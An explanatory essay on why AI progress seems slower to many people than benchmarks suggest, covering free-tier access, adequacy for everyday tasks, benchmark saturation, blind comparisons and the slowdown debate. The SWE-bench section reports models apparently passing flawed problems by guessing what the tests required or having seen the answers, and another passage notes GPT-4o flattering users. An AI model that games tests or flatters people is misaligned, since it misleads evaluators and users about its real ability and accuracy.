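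The rising bills also reflect longer jobs. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a model costs about 3% of what a person would charge for a task as long as the model's time horizon, and this share has not risen as models have improved. A business that gives a model a whole day's programming may pay far more per request than it did in 2023 and still spend less than it would on a programmer.

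People have also used the savings to buy more AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computation grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew by over 2,000% a year. Together, these figures imply that the cost of a unit of output fell by a factor of about nine each year. They aren't an independent check on the price studies, because the quality adjustment relies partly on how fast prices fell.

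Falling prices matter most to developers with a fixed task. Professionals who always want the best model are usually affected more by the rising cost of frontier models, although there are exceptions such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat its predecessor at less than a third of the cost. Free users are affected by both trends, because falling prices improve the model they get while rising frontier costs delay their access to the best one. They can see steady improvement and still be using a model only as good as the one paying customers had months before.

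## Free tiers and outdated impressions

People judge AI mostly by the models they have tried, and few people try the best ones. One reason is that their access tier (free, paid or professional) determines which model answers and how long it works. Their last serious trial may also have been long ago, so someone who gave up on chatbots in early 2024 is still judging AI by the models available then.

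Both delays make AI seem worse than it is. It's less obvious that they make progress seem slower, because a person who is always a year behind still sees the same improvements.

### The argument about access

In 2023, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked his audiences about this. In a December remark that Willison posted, he wrote that almost everyone raised a hand for the free version of ChatGPT and almost no one for GPT-4. He increasingly thought OpenAI's decision to give away the "bad" AI was why most people shrugged at a technology that seemed so important to a minority.

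Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made a similar argument in April 2026. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reported that he saw a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". One group, he argued, had tried free ChatGPT at some point the year before and let it shape their views too much. The other group paid for the best coding agents and used them at work, mostly in the technical fields where he thought the gains were largest.

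Axios described three camps: doubters, who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots; power users, who run agents around the clock; and resisters, who understand AI and want no part of it. The resisters show that people can dislike AI without being out of date.

Mollick and Karpathy explain why people disagree about how good AI is, but not why anyone would think its progress had slowed. Someone who tries AI once learns only how good it was that day. They would have to try it a second time to see any progress, and a third time to see that progress slow.

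Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) summarises a video in which Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy head, said that AI at any given cost and speed keeps improving steadily, but that the rate depends on which class of model a person follows. Progress looks faster to people who follow reasoning models than to people who follow quick ones, faster still with the "Pro" models that work longest on each answer, and fastest with the expensive models that companies use only internally. Gundlach and colleagues found that science scores rose more slowly at a fixed cost, which offers some support for this.

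Brundage's argument matters for newcomers because ChatGPT began as a free product. On its first day, people who paid nothing were using OpenAI's newest model. Those who stayed on the free version were later using a cheaper class of model instead of the most advanced one.

Progress looks slower to free users when they fall further behind the best model. Suppose the best model's capability at time t is C(t), and free users are L(t) months behind. They see C(t − L(t)), which improves at the frontier's pace from L(t) months ago multiplied by 1 − L′(t), where L′(t) is the rate at which the delay grows. If the delay is constant, L′(t) is zero and they see the full pace. If it grows by half a month every month, they see half that pace. If it grows by a month every month, they see no progress until the company upgrades them, and then they see all the progress they missed at once.

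### Two users over four years

The table compares two hypothetical people who started using ChatGPT on its first day. One never pays, while the other subscribes as soon as there is a reason to and always picks the best model available. The table shows when each would have had a new model or agent to notice, based mainly on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). It leaves out GPT-5.1 and smaller updates.

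| Date | Free user | Subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 14 March 2023 | No change | GPT-4 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| September and December 2024 | No change | o1-preview, then o1 |
| 16 April 2025 | No change | o3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, mostly without reasoning | GPT-5, with reasoning on request |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
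| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| April and May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 (April) |
| July 2026 | No change | ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September and October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna (October) | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol |

When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI said there were "no updates to free accounts". The free user then waited until May 2024, more than 17 months after their first day, for a new model, GPT-4o. Willison (2024) wrote that OpenAI had never before given its best model directly to people who didn't pay, though the original ChatGPT was arguably an exception. Even then, free users could send GPT-4o only a limited number of messages before ChatGPT switched them back to GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*.

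In early 2024, a free user had good reason to think that AI had stalled. Someone who tried the free version of ChatGPT in December 2022 and went back to it in April 2024 would have found more or less the same model. If they never tried it again, they would still have that impression today.

Free users' next wait was almost as long. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the best models improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than they had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He was comparing GPT-4 Turbo with o3, neither of which was the model free users normally had.

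But the free user's upgrades were large when they came. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4o scored about 10 points higher than GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o. The subscriber got those 21 points in three steps, with 14 from o1, 4 from o3 and 3 from GPT-5. On 7 August 2025, the subscriber therefore got a small improvement, while the free user could have had their largest yet. Using the free tier delays improvements without stopping them, and it can't be the main reason for the disappointment with GPT-5, because the people disappointed were subscribers.

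Since then, free users have had a new default model every two or three months. They now mostly get smaller models than paying users, rather than the same models later. NDTV reported that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 to paying customers in April 2026 but gave everyone GPT-5.5 Instant in May. In August, OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats and moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder described the change as more chats with a weaker model.

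The weaker model was still clearly more accurate than the one it replaced. Luna's answers to medical, legal and financial questions were 62% less likely than GPT-5.5 Instant's to contain a factual error, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The reduction for Sol, the subscribers' model, was 68%, so free users got most of the benefit. Neowin reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor in the same three fields. The tests count different things, so the two reductions can't be multiplied, but a free user who asked such questions in April and again in late August should have noticed the difference.

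### Who used the reasoning models

Free users got the 21-point step in August 2025 only if they got GPT-5 at full strength, and most didn't. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted two days after the launch, Mollick complained that asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. Only people who paid and knew which version to pick could be sure of getting the best. Mollick pointed to a ranking that placed GPT-5 first when it reasoned at length, but below GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning, when it reasoned as little as possible.

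Sam Altman then said that before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users used reasoning models on a given day, compared with 7% of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan. A few days after the launch, 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers did.

The low share among subscribers is more surprising. They had been able to use o1 for eight months and o3 for almost four, yet on a typical day 93% of them used neither. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had ever used ChatGPT's menu to switch from GPT-4o to a better model. Daily figures miss people who used a reasoning model once a week, but subscribers clearly didn't always use the best models they were paying for.

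Fast Company (2025) used Altman's figures to explain GPT-5's muted reception, but the explanation is only partly convincing. People who had never used a reasoning model before ChatGPT began giving them one automatically should have been the most impressed. The explanation works better for the 93% of free users who still didn't use one on a given day. If their quick answers were about as good as the ranking suggests, their new model was not much better than GPT-4o and had a colder personality.

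Altman expected reasoning use to grow a lot, and raised the limits for subscribers. Dataconomy (2025) reported that he also warned of "capacity trade-offs", such as between existing users and new ones. Four months later, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to the reasoning model. They could still select it from a menu, but few people had done that before GPT-5, so the share of free users using reasoning probably fell. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure.

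Most ChatGPT users don't pay. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans put the paying share at 5% of 800 to 900 million weekly users. If free and paying users still used reasoning models at their August 2025 rates, about 8% of all users would have used one on a given day. Evans also found that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day on average. People who use a chatbot this little have few chances to notice that it has improved, whichever model they get.

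### Who uses agents

Even fewer people use agents, which carry out long tasks instead of answering questions. OpenAI's two main agents are Codex, which began as a tool for programmers, and ChatGPT Work, which does research and makes documents and spreadsheets. Together they passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). That is a little over 1% of Evans's February figure for ChatGPT users. Counting other companies' agents would raise the share, but it would still be small.

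Codex use is growing quickly, though, from 5 million weekly users at the end of May to about 8 million by mid-July. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20% of Codex users do office work rather than programming, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

Almost everyone at OpenAI uses agents. OpenAI reported that by mid-2026 its average engineer produced 99% of their output with Codex and 1% with ChatGPT, and its average lawyer or recruiter produced more than 85% with Codex. These shares overstate how much of the work agents do, because they measure text and an agent writes far more text per task than a chatbot does. Still, OpenAI employees who talk about the speed of AI spend their days with tools that nearly all of the company's customers have never used.

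### How impressions go out of date

Rules at work can also leave people with outdated impressions of AI. Dave Kasten, the campaigner who heard so much in Washington about GPT-5's failure, said many of the people asking him about it barely used AI. In the typical case he described, in both government and business, regulations stop someone from using one company's model at work, so they know only the one they happened to start with at home.

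Some parts of a product also lag behind others. In September 2025 OpenAI was still improving a version of ChatGPT's voice mode that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. Anyone who spoke to it was judging AI by a model more than a year old, even though typing would have given them GPT-5. Karpathy mentioned popular videos of the voice mode failing at simple questions. Viewers can't tell from these videos how old the model is or how it compares with the best one.

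People can also misremember old models, even if they keep up with new ones. After the GPT-5 launch, Peter Gostev, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, went back to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. He thought people had forgotten how bad it was. Someone who remembers GPT-4 as better than it was will underestimate how much models have improved since. Few users can check, because OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and GPT-4o in February 2026.

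### Would better access change people's minds?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether using free models makes people think progress has slowed. A good experiment would give a random group of free users the best models for a few months, and ask both them and a control group whether AI was speeding up or slowing down, before and after. Without one, comparisons between light and heavy users are hard to interpret. Anthropic found in March 2026 that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, according to Axios. Practice may have made them better at using AI, or people who had no success may have stopped using it.

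OpenAI's upgrades to the free tier provide a rough test of whether poor access had kept most people from seeing how fast AI was improving. Between the polls of spring 2024 and March 2026, free users went from GPT-3.5, or a brand-new GPT-4o, to GPT-5 and several successors. If poor access had been the obstacle, the share of people who found AI faster than expected should have risen, but it stayed the same. Rising expectations may have offset the effect of better models, but there is no sign in the polls that those models changed many people's views.

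Poor access also can't explain why some people with the best models still thought progress had slowed. In *OpenAI Progress*, an August 2025 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one regular user called the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the biggest because it turned a "party trick" into something sometimes useful.

The same commenter also thought GPT-4o was a decent leap, and first considered paying when it came out. One of Mowshowitz's readers accepted that AI was progressing but was underwhelmed by GPT-5, partly because models still inserted random code into large software projects and deleted parts of them. Interconnects, whose author studies these models closely, described GPT-5 as a sign that AI was on a more traditional technological path, where price and product matter as well as raw performance.

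These are only a few opinions, but they fit the table, since people who had followed every paid model got the smallest improvement from GPT-5. Outdated impressions better explain why so many other people readily believed the story.

Evans doubts that a better model would make much difference to light users. Someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week may have the same problem with its successor.

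## When the older model was already good enough

Even someone with full access to the best model may see little improvement if the old one already did what they wanted. If a chatbot could tidy up an email well in 2023, a 2026 model can't do it much better. Adequacy means that a model does a person's usual tasks so well that further improvement is hard to notice. It can affect both paying and free users.

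### How steady progress can look like a slowdown

A simple formula is enough to produce the effect:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

This is the curve Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, with the slope set to 1. The table gives the chance of success on an easy task and a hard one as ability rises in equal steps.

| Task | Ability 0 | Ability 3 | Ability 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
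| Easy (difficulty −3) | 95.3% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% |

When ability rises from 0 to 3, errors on the easy task fall about nineteenfold. Someone who does the task five times a week goes from one error a month to one in a year and a half. But even with the old model, about a third of months would pass without an error, so the user would need about 12 weeks of perfect results to be fairly sure that anything had changed.

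On the hard task, the same rise in ability is obvious within days. In five attempts, the old model has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, and the new one has a 97% chance.

The hard task eventually becomes easy too. At ability 9 the model would succeed 99.8% of the time, so three equal steps in ability raise its success rate by 45 points, another 45, and then 4.5. A person who used AI only for this task would see two big improvements followed by almost nothing. They would be wrong to conclude that the models had nearly stopped improving, because the third step in ability was as large as each of the first two.

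If everyday tasks had the same slope as the ARC-AGI puzzles, a rise of 3 would correspond to about 14 points on Epoch's index, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. This is only an illustration, because nobody has used this scale to measure how difficult it is to tidy up an email.

The argument also depends on people continuing to do the same things. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users become more active over time, and attributes this to both better models and the discovery of new uses. Someone who keeps moving to harder tasks will continue to see large improvements.

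### What happened to the tests

Benchmarks, like users' everyday tasks, can be too easy to show much improvement. After GPT-4, scores on MMLU and HumanEval had little room left to rise. GPT-5's gain looked far larger on SWE-bench Verified, which still had plenty of room because it requires models to fix real faults in open-source software.

The lack of room explains only part of the difference. Running the formula backwards converts a score into ability minus difficulty. That value rose by 1.9 on HumanEval between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by 4.2 on SWE-bench Verified between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5. If both tests measured the same ability with the same slope, the two rises should have been similar. The slopes may differ, but models probably also improved more at repairing large programs than at writing short functions.

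SWE-bench Verified has since become saturated too. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI looked into whether the models or the test were limiting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the test required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the name of a function.

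OpenAI also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and the human programmer's fix from only the problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

Two months later, in a forum discussion of *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of the benchmark's creators called it saturated at 93.9%, a score an Anthropic model had reached. The 82 problems that OpenAI's audit found flawed make up about 16% of the benchmark, so that model must have passed at least 50 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the answers.

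OpenAI had recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is good enough for the job, either, because that depends on what the user needs. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain software used in SWE-bench reviewed fixes by several models, including GPT-5. They would have turned down many of the fixes that had passed the test.

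### What people use chatbots for

The largest study of ChatGPT use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, just before GPT-5. It found that practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. To protect users' privacy, the team, which included economists from OpenAI and Harvard, had software sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Grounding Page's *How People Are Using ChatGPT* puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations.

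Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, according to National Review's summary of the study. About 10% were requests for tutoring or teaching. Writing was the main use at work, accounting for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied.

These figures understate how much programming people do with AI, since the study left out business products and specialised coding tools. But they are a good guide to what a typical ChatGPT user sees.

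In Pew's survey from February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found similar uses among American adults. They found that 42% used chatbots to search for information, or about 86% of chatbot users, and 38% of those with jobs used them for work. Of all adults, 25% used them for fun, 24% to make or edit images or videos, 20% for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness, 13% for news, and 10% for emotional support.

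Most of these requests are probably easy for a modern model, but the evidence is thin. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) counted the signs of difficulty in each of a million requests from its chatbot comparison site. Only about 20% had six or more. People who visit a site to compare chatbots probably ask harder questions than most users do, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

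People can also judge the results of some uses better than others. Someone who asks for a shorter version of their own email can see at once whether it is good, but someone who asks about a medicine usually can't tell whether the answer is right. The old model may have seemed good enough to that person even when its answer was wrong.

At a dinner with reporters a week after GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman said that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and weren't going to get much better at it, as Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported. He was talking about ordinary conversation, and added that AI had passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person. He had just said that the models were still improving rapidly, and he rejected the idea that AI was hitting a wall, though critics could quote his remark about chat as an admission that progress had stalled.

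Altman had a disappointing launch to defend, and it suited him to suggest that chat could not improve any further. Later releases are evidence against the strong version of his claim, because they show that chat could still become more accurate, even if the conversation already seemed fluent. The model that OpenAI gave free users in August 2026 made far fewer factual errors than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial questions.

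### Where the improvement went

Much of the progress since 2024 has been in programming and mathematics, partly because computers can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This requires a quick, reliable way to distinguish success from failure. Software can run a program's tests or compare a result with the known solution as often as needed. There is no similarly reliable test for a good letter of condolence, so developers need ratings from people or another model, which are slower to collect or easier to earn with a bad answer.

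The gains on hard technical tests were large. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, GPT-4 correctly answered 31% of the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5 answered 85%. On FrontierMath, GPT-4o scored 0% and GPT-5 25%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on that test's hardest level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Other abilities improved too. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday common sense, GPT-4 Turbo scored 25% and GPT-5 scored 57%, according to Epoch's data. Progress outside code and mathematics may still have slowed, a possibility discussed under the rival explanation.

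Garrison Lovely argued in January 2025 that progress was becoming "increasingly illegible". He wrote in Obsolete that everyday users still used chatbots that couldn't count the letter R in "strawberry", and that most users would never notice better answers to graduate-level science questions because they never ask any.

Mathematics is the clearest case. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also announced two new results about the gaps between prime numbers. The subject is easy to explain. A prime can be divided only by 1 and itself, and the gap between 23 and the next prime, 29, is six. But it takes a specialist to tell whether a new theorem about such gaps is a small refinement or something mathematicians had wanted for decades. The results also don't make the model any better at helping most people with everyday tasks like writing a shopping list.

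Many people may not be surprised that a model can prove a theorem. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for as long as most users can remember, and someone who doesn't know how a proof differs from a long calculation could assume that proofs are easy for computers too. Programming is a little different, since a person who can't read code can still see whether an app works, though they would only check if they wanted an app.

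### Can people tell the models apart?

Blind comparisons, in which people judge two answers without knowing which model wrote each, test more directly whether the older model was good enough. If it was, people should find it hard to prefer the newer model's answers.

After the GPT-5 launch, an anonymous developer built a website where anyone could compare its answers with GPT-4o's over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. People chose whether to post, so this is weak evidence of what visitors thought overall. The developer also used the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason, and told both models to write short answers without formatting. These settings made the test fairer but removed some differences a user might have noticed. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5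 made 80% fewer factual errors than its predecessor, but only when it was reasoning.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, ran a more careful test of the same pair. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations in which both models replied. Neither the participants nor the organisers knew which model was which. GPT-4o won 48% of the time, GPT-5 won 43%, and 9% were ties.

This gap isn't strong evidence of the clear preference for GPT-4o that Surge AI reports. If people had no preference, about one in eight such experiments would still show a gap at least as wide, assuming the conversations were independent. The study covered only casual chat, venting and sensitive advice, so it couldn't detect any advantage in science or difficult reasoning. GPT-5 was less flattering, an improvement that some people disliked. Evaluators complained of flattery in 2% of its conversations,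 compared with 9% of GPT-4o's.

Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, runs a comparison site that asks people to choose between two answers in the middle of their own conversations. The company's *SEAL Showdown* found that users ranked GPT-5 lower the more it reasoned. After an adjustment for style, it came 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. The benchmark ranking that Ethan Mollick had pointed to put the same model first when it reasoned at length.

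GPT-5 didn't clearly do better on harder questions. Scale AI found no convincing improvement in its ranking on programming requests. When Scale AI asked people to write questions to compare the models, GPT-5 won only 31% of 80 comparisons with the older GPT-4.1.

People preferred the older model's answers. Adequacy alone can't explain that, because people who found both models good enough should have split about evenly. Scale AI notes that OpenAI had tuned this version of GPT-5 for programming tools and agents. The version made for chat, which doesn't reason, tied for first place, so chat users did like a newer model, but not because it reasoned more.

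The wait may be partly why people disliked reasoning in practice. In a poll by the research company Gartner, one security executive complained that GPT-5's default reasoning added about a minute's delay without improving the answers. A third of the 53 respondents found GPT-5 about the same as earlier versions, while 48% found it better. The respondents chose to take part and were not typical users, so these percentages mean little.

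The best evidence on difficulty comes from *Studying the Frontier* by LMArena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena. It uses votes up to 1 December 2025 to compare each model's rating on the hardest questions from expert users with its rating on general questions. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on the expert questions than on general ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5 family and its o3 and o4 reasoning models scored 14 to 35 points higher.

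The newer models' lead was therefore 43 to 74 points larger on expert questions than on general ones, a real but modest difference. With a gap of that size, if two models were tied on general questions, voters would choose the newer one 56% to 60% of the time on expert questions.

The same data shows a more striking contrast between Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1. On general questions they were only 5 points apart, which means a nearly even split of the votes. On expert questions Claude led by 105 points, enough to win about 65% of the votes. Both models were new, so the comparison doesn't measure progress over time, but it does confirm that ordinary questions can hide a large difference in ability.

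All these votes measure what people like when they read an answer. A confident mistake can win if the voter doesn't know the subject.

### Errors that have not gone away

Chatbots are not yet good enough for everyday use, because people still often run into mistakes that matter. Looking up the news is an ordinary use, yet the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases it tested in 2025, according to Voronoi. Newer models may do better.

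Newer models also still guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, uses difficult factual questions to measure this. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November 2026, the firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

The 59% applies only to questions the model doesn't know the answer to. A model that knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed at this rate on the rest would be wrong about a fifth of the time. The questions are also harder than most of what people ask, because the firm removed the ones that too many models could answer.

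OpenAI's models guess less often than they used to, although the decline hasn't been steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean that guessing increased, because the firm changed its questions in between.

OpenAI's own measurements suggest a larger improvement, with a hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 9.4% for its predecessor (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). OpenAI revised its figures after the launch, which is a reason for some caution.

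Not every company's model guesses this often. On the Artificial Analysis test, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. So how often people encounter this fault can depend on which chatbot they use, and someone who concludes from ChatGPT that AI will always make things up is judging the field by one company's choices.

A user who sees no progress may therefore be satisfied, or may be noticing a fault that hasn't gone away. Pew's survey suggests that satisfaction is more common. Gottfried and colleagues' figures imply that about 61% of chatbot users think chatbots help their productivity, 10% think they hurt it and 29% see no effect. But people can find a tool helpful and still be annoyed by its mistakes, and Pew didn't ask whether the chatbots had improved.

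The older model's adequacy probably explains the impression of slow progress better for some tasks than for others. It is a good explanation for people who have a chatbot polish their own text, because the chatbot has few opportunities to invent facts and they can reject a bad version at a glance. It works less well for people who look things up. They may see a mistake in 2026 that looks just like one from 2023 and conclude that nothing has changed, because a single mistake doesn't show how rare such mistakes have become.

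Some of those people have good reason to be unimpressed even if they know the error rate. If OpenAI's figures applied to everyday questions, someone who asked 1,000 a year would get 20 invented answers instead of 94. A lawyer who can't tell which 20 are invented still has to check all 1,000. The improvement saves that lawyer very little time until the answers are reliable enough, or the model indicates uncertainty well enough, that the lawyer can skip some of the checks.

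## The rival explanation: progress did slow

According to the five explanations so far, the impression of a slowdown is mistaken, or at least incomplete. But some of the people who argued in 2024 and 2025 that AI progress was slowing had good evidence.

"AI has slowed down" can mean three things. The slowdown may be general, with models improving more slowly at nearly everything. It may be uneven, with models improving as fast as before in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but more slowly elsewhere. Or models may be improving quickly while work and daily life change little. Any of these could give a newcomer the same impression.

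### Diminishing returns from larger training runs

Until 2024, developers improved their language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computation.

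So returns from scaling had been diminishing from the start. Scaling worked anyway, because companies kept multiplying their budgets and small falls in prediction error brought large gains in what models could do.

In November 2024, The Information reported that this second link was weakening. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some staff thought it was no more reliable at programming. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic.

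Ilya Sutskever's opinion carried particular weight because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he had done as much as anyone to promote scaling. By then he had left to found his own company, and he told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training had levelled off. At the NeurIPS research conference that December, he explained that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. He predicted that pre-training as the field knew it would end, but he expected progress to continue through agents, artificially generated data and longer reasoning.

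Gary Marcus was more pessimistic. He had long argued that larger models would still invent facts and reason badly, and he took the reports as confirmation. He also concluded that if every company ended up with a model of about the same quality, they would have to compete on price, and investors who had paid for the prospect of AGI would lose their money. He forecast that 2025 might pass without a model that the community considered a big enough leap to be called GPT-5. He thought models like o1 might do well where developers could generate good training data, but be only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere.

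OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, it scores 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, which had come out almost two years earlier. That is 5.8 points a year, compared with about 7 points in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Progress from the older approach seems to have slowed a little, as reported, though the error ranges are too wide to be sure. GPT-4.5 also scored 5 points lower than o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks before.

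Sutskever's forecast held up well, at least for the next year. He may have underestimated pre-training, since Google's Oriol Vinyals credited better pre-training for part of the large improvement in Gemini 3 in November 2025. Marcus also predicted GPT-5's reception well. But when he told TIME that the field seemed stuck, OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, the first of the kind of model that would restart progress. He could answer that he had only ever doubted pure scaling, and that training a model by trial and error on problems with known answers is a different method. That would defend his prediction about scaling, but the prediction would then not be evidence of whether AI as a whole slowed down.

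### The case after o1 and GPT-5

Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful argument in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024). They thought it was too early to conclude that scaling had stopped working. They also advised readers not to rely on the opinions of industry leaders, who had switched from one confident claim to the opposite within weeks and had a poor record of predicting AI.

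They expected reasoning models to improve quickly but unevenly, with large gains in areas such as mathematics and programming, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, and much smaller gains in areas such as writing. They also thought that better models were only weakly connected to economic effects, because companies first have to build useful products and people have to adopt them. Their essay anticipated both of the narrower slowdowns but did not claim a general one.

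After GPT-5 came out, Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. He argued mainly that language models still fail on problems unlike those they were trained on. He cited a study from Arizona State University in which step-by-step reasoning broke down as soon as the test problems differed from the training problems. The researchers trained their own small models for the study, so it is unclear how far the results apply to GPT-5.

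Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, gave the most complete version of the slowdown story in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (August 2025). He compared pre-training to building a car and the later stages of training to souping it up. He argued that companies had turned to the later stages because building bigger models was no longer worthwhile. He expected gradual improvement over the next few years, with big changes in a few professions but no major disruption of the job market. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones, although the newer models scored better on benchmarks.

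Later progress counts against the car comparison. By September 2026 the top score on Epoch AI's index was 16 points above GPT-5's, more than the 14 points between GPT-4o and o1. Developers made large gains from the stages that Newport thought of as tuning. His forecast about jobs and Marcus's remark about companies are about the effects of AI, so a benchmark can't show whether they are right.

### Did the pace fall?

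If there had been a general slowdown, the measurements should show a lower pace after 2023 or 2024. They show the opposite.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, analysis of December 2025 | 8.3 points a year before April 2024 | 15.5 points a year after it |
| Epoch's index, analysis of September 2026 | 6 points a year for models without reasoning | 14 points a year for reasoning models |
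| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 196 days, from 2019 on | Doubling every 131 days, from 2023 on |
| Anthropic's internal index | Pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times that pace |

In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date when the top score began to rise faster. The best fit was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. On METR's time horizon, it found a smaller acceleration, 40%, in October 2024. These dates are approximate, and a sudden jump, such as o1-mini's in September 2024, can make the bend in a fitted line appear earlier than it happened.

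In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter test, which a curve couldn't pass just by fitting past data. It took eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, and fitted each to the data up to a certain point. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another AI model to the data, and repeated the process.

Epoch applied it to four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and a programming test called WeirdML. On the first three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't give a precise rate. WeirdML showed neither acceleration nor slowdown.

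Epoch's trend for reasoning models in the September 2026 data uses models up to June. Extended to 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, it gives 165.3 points, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The trend for models without reasoning, extended to the same day, gives only about 145, roughly what the best public model had scored in the spring of 2025. People who expected progress from the old approach to slow were therefore right that it could not have kept up the pace, but the new approach more than made up for it.

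METR estimates doubling times by fitting a straight line to the time horizons of record-setting models, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. With the old set, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, with a range of 129 to 211. That range includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so progress may not have accelerated. With the new set, the estimate is 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161, which excludes 196.

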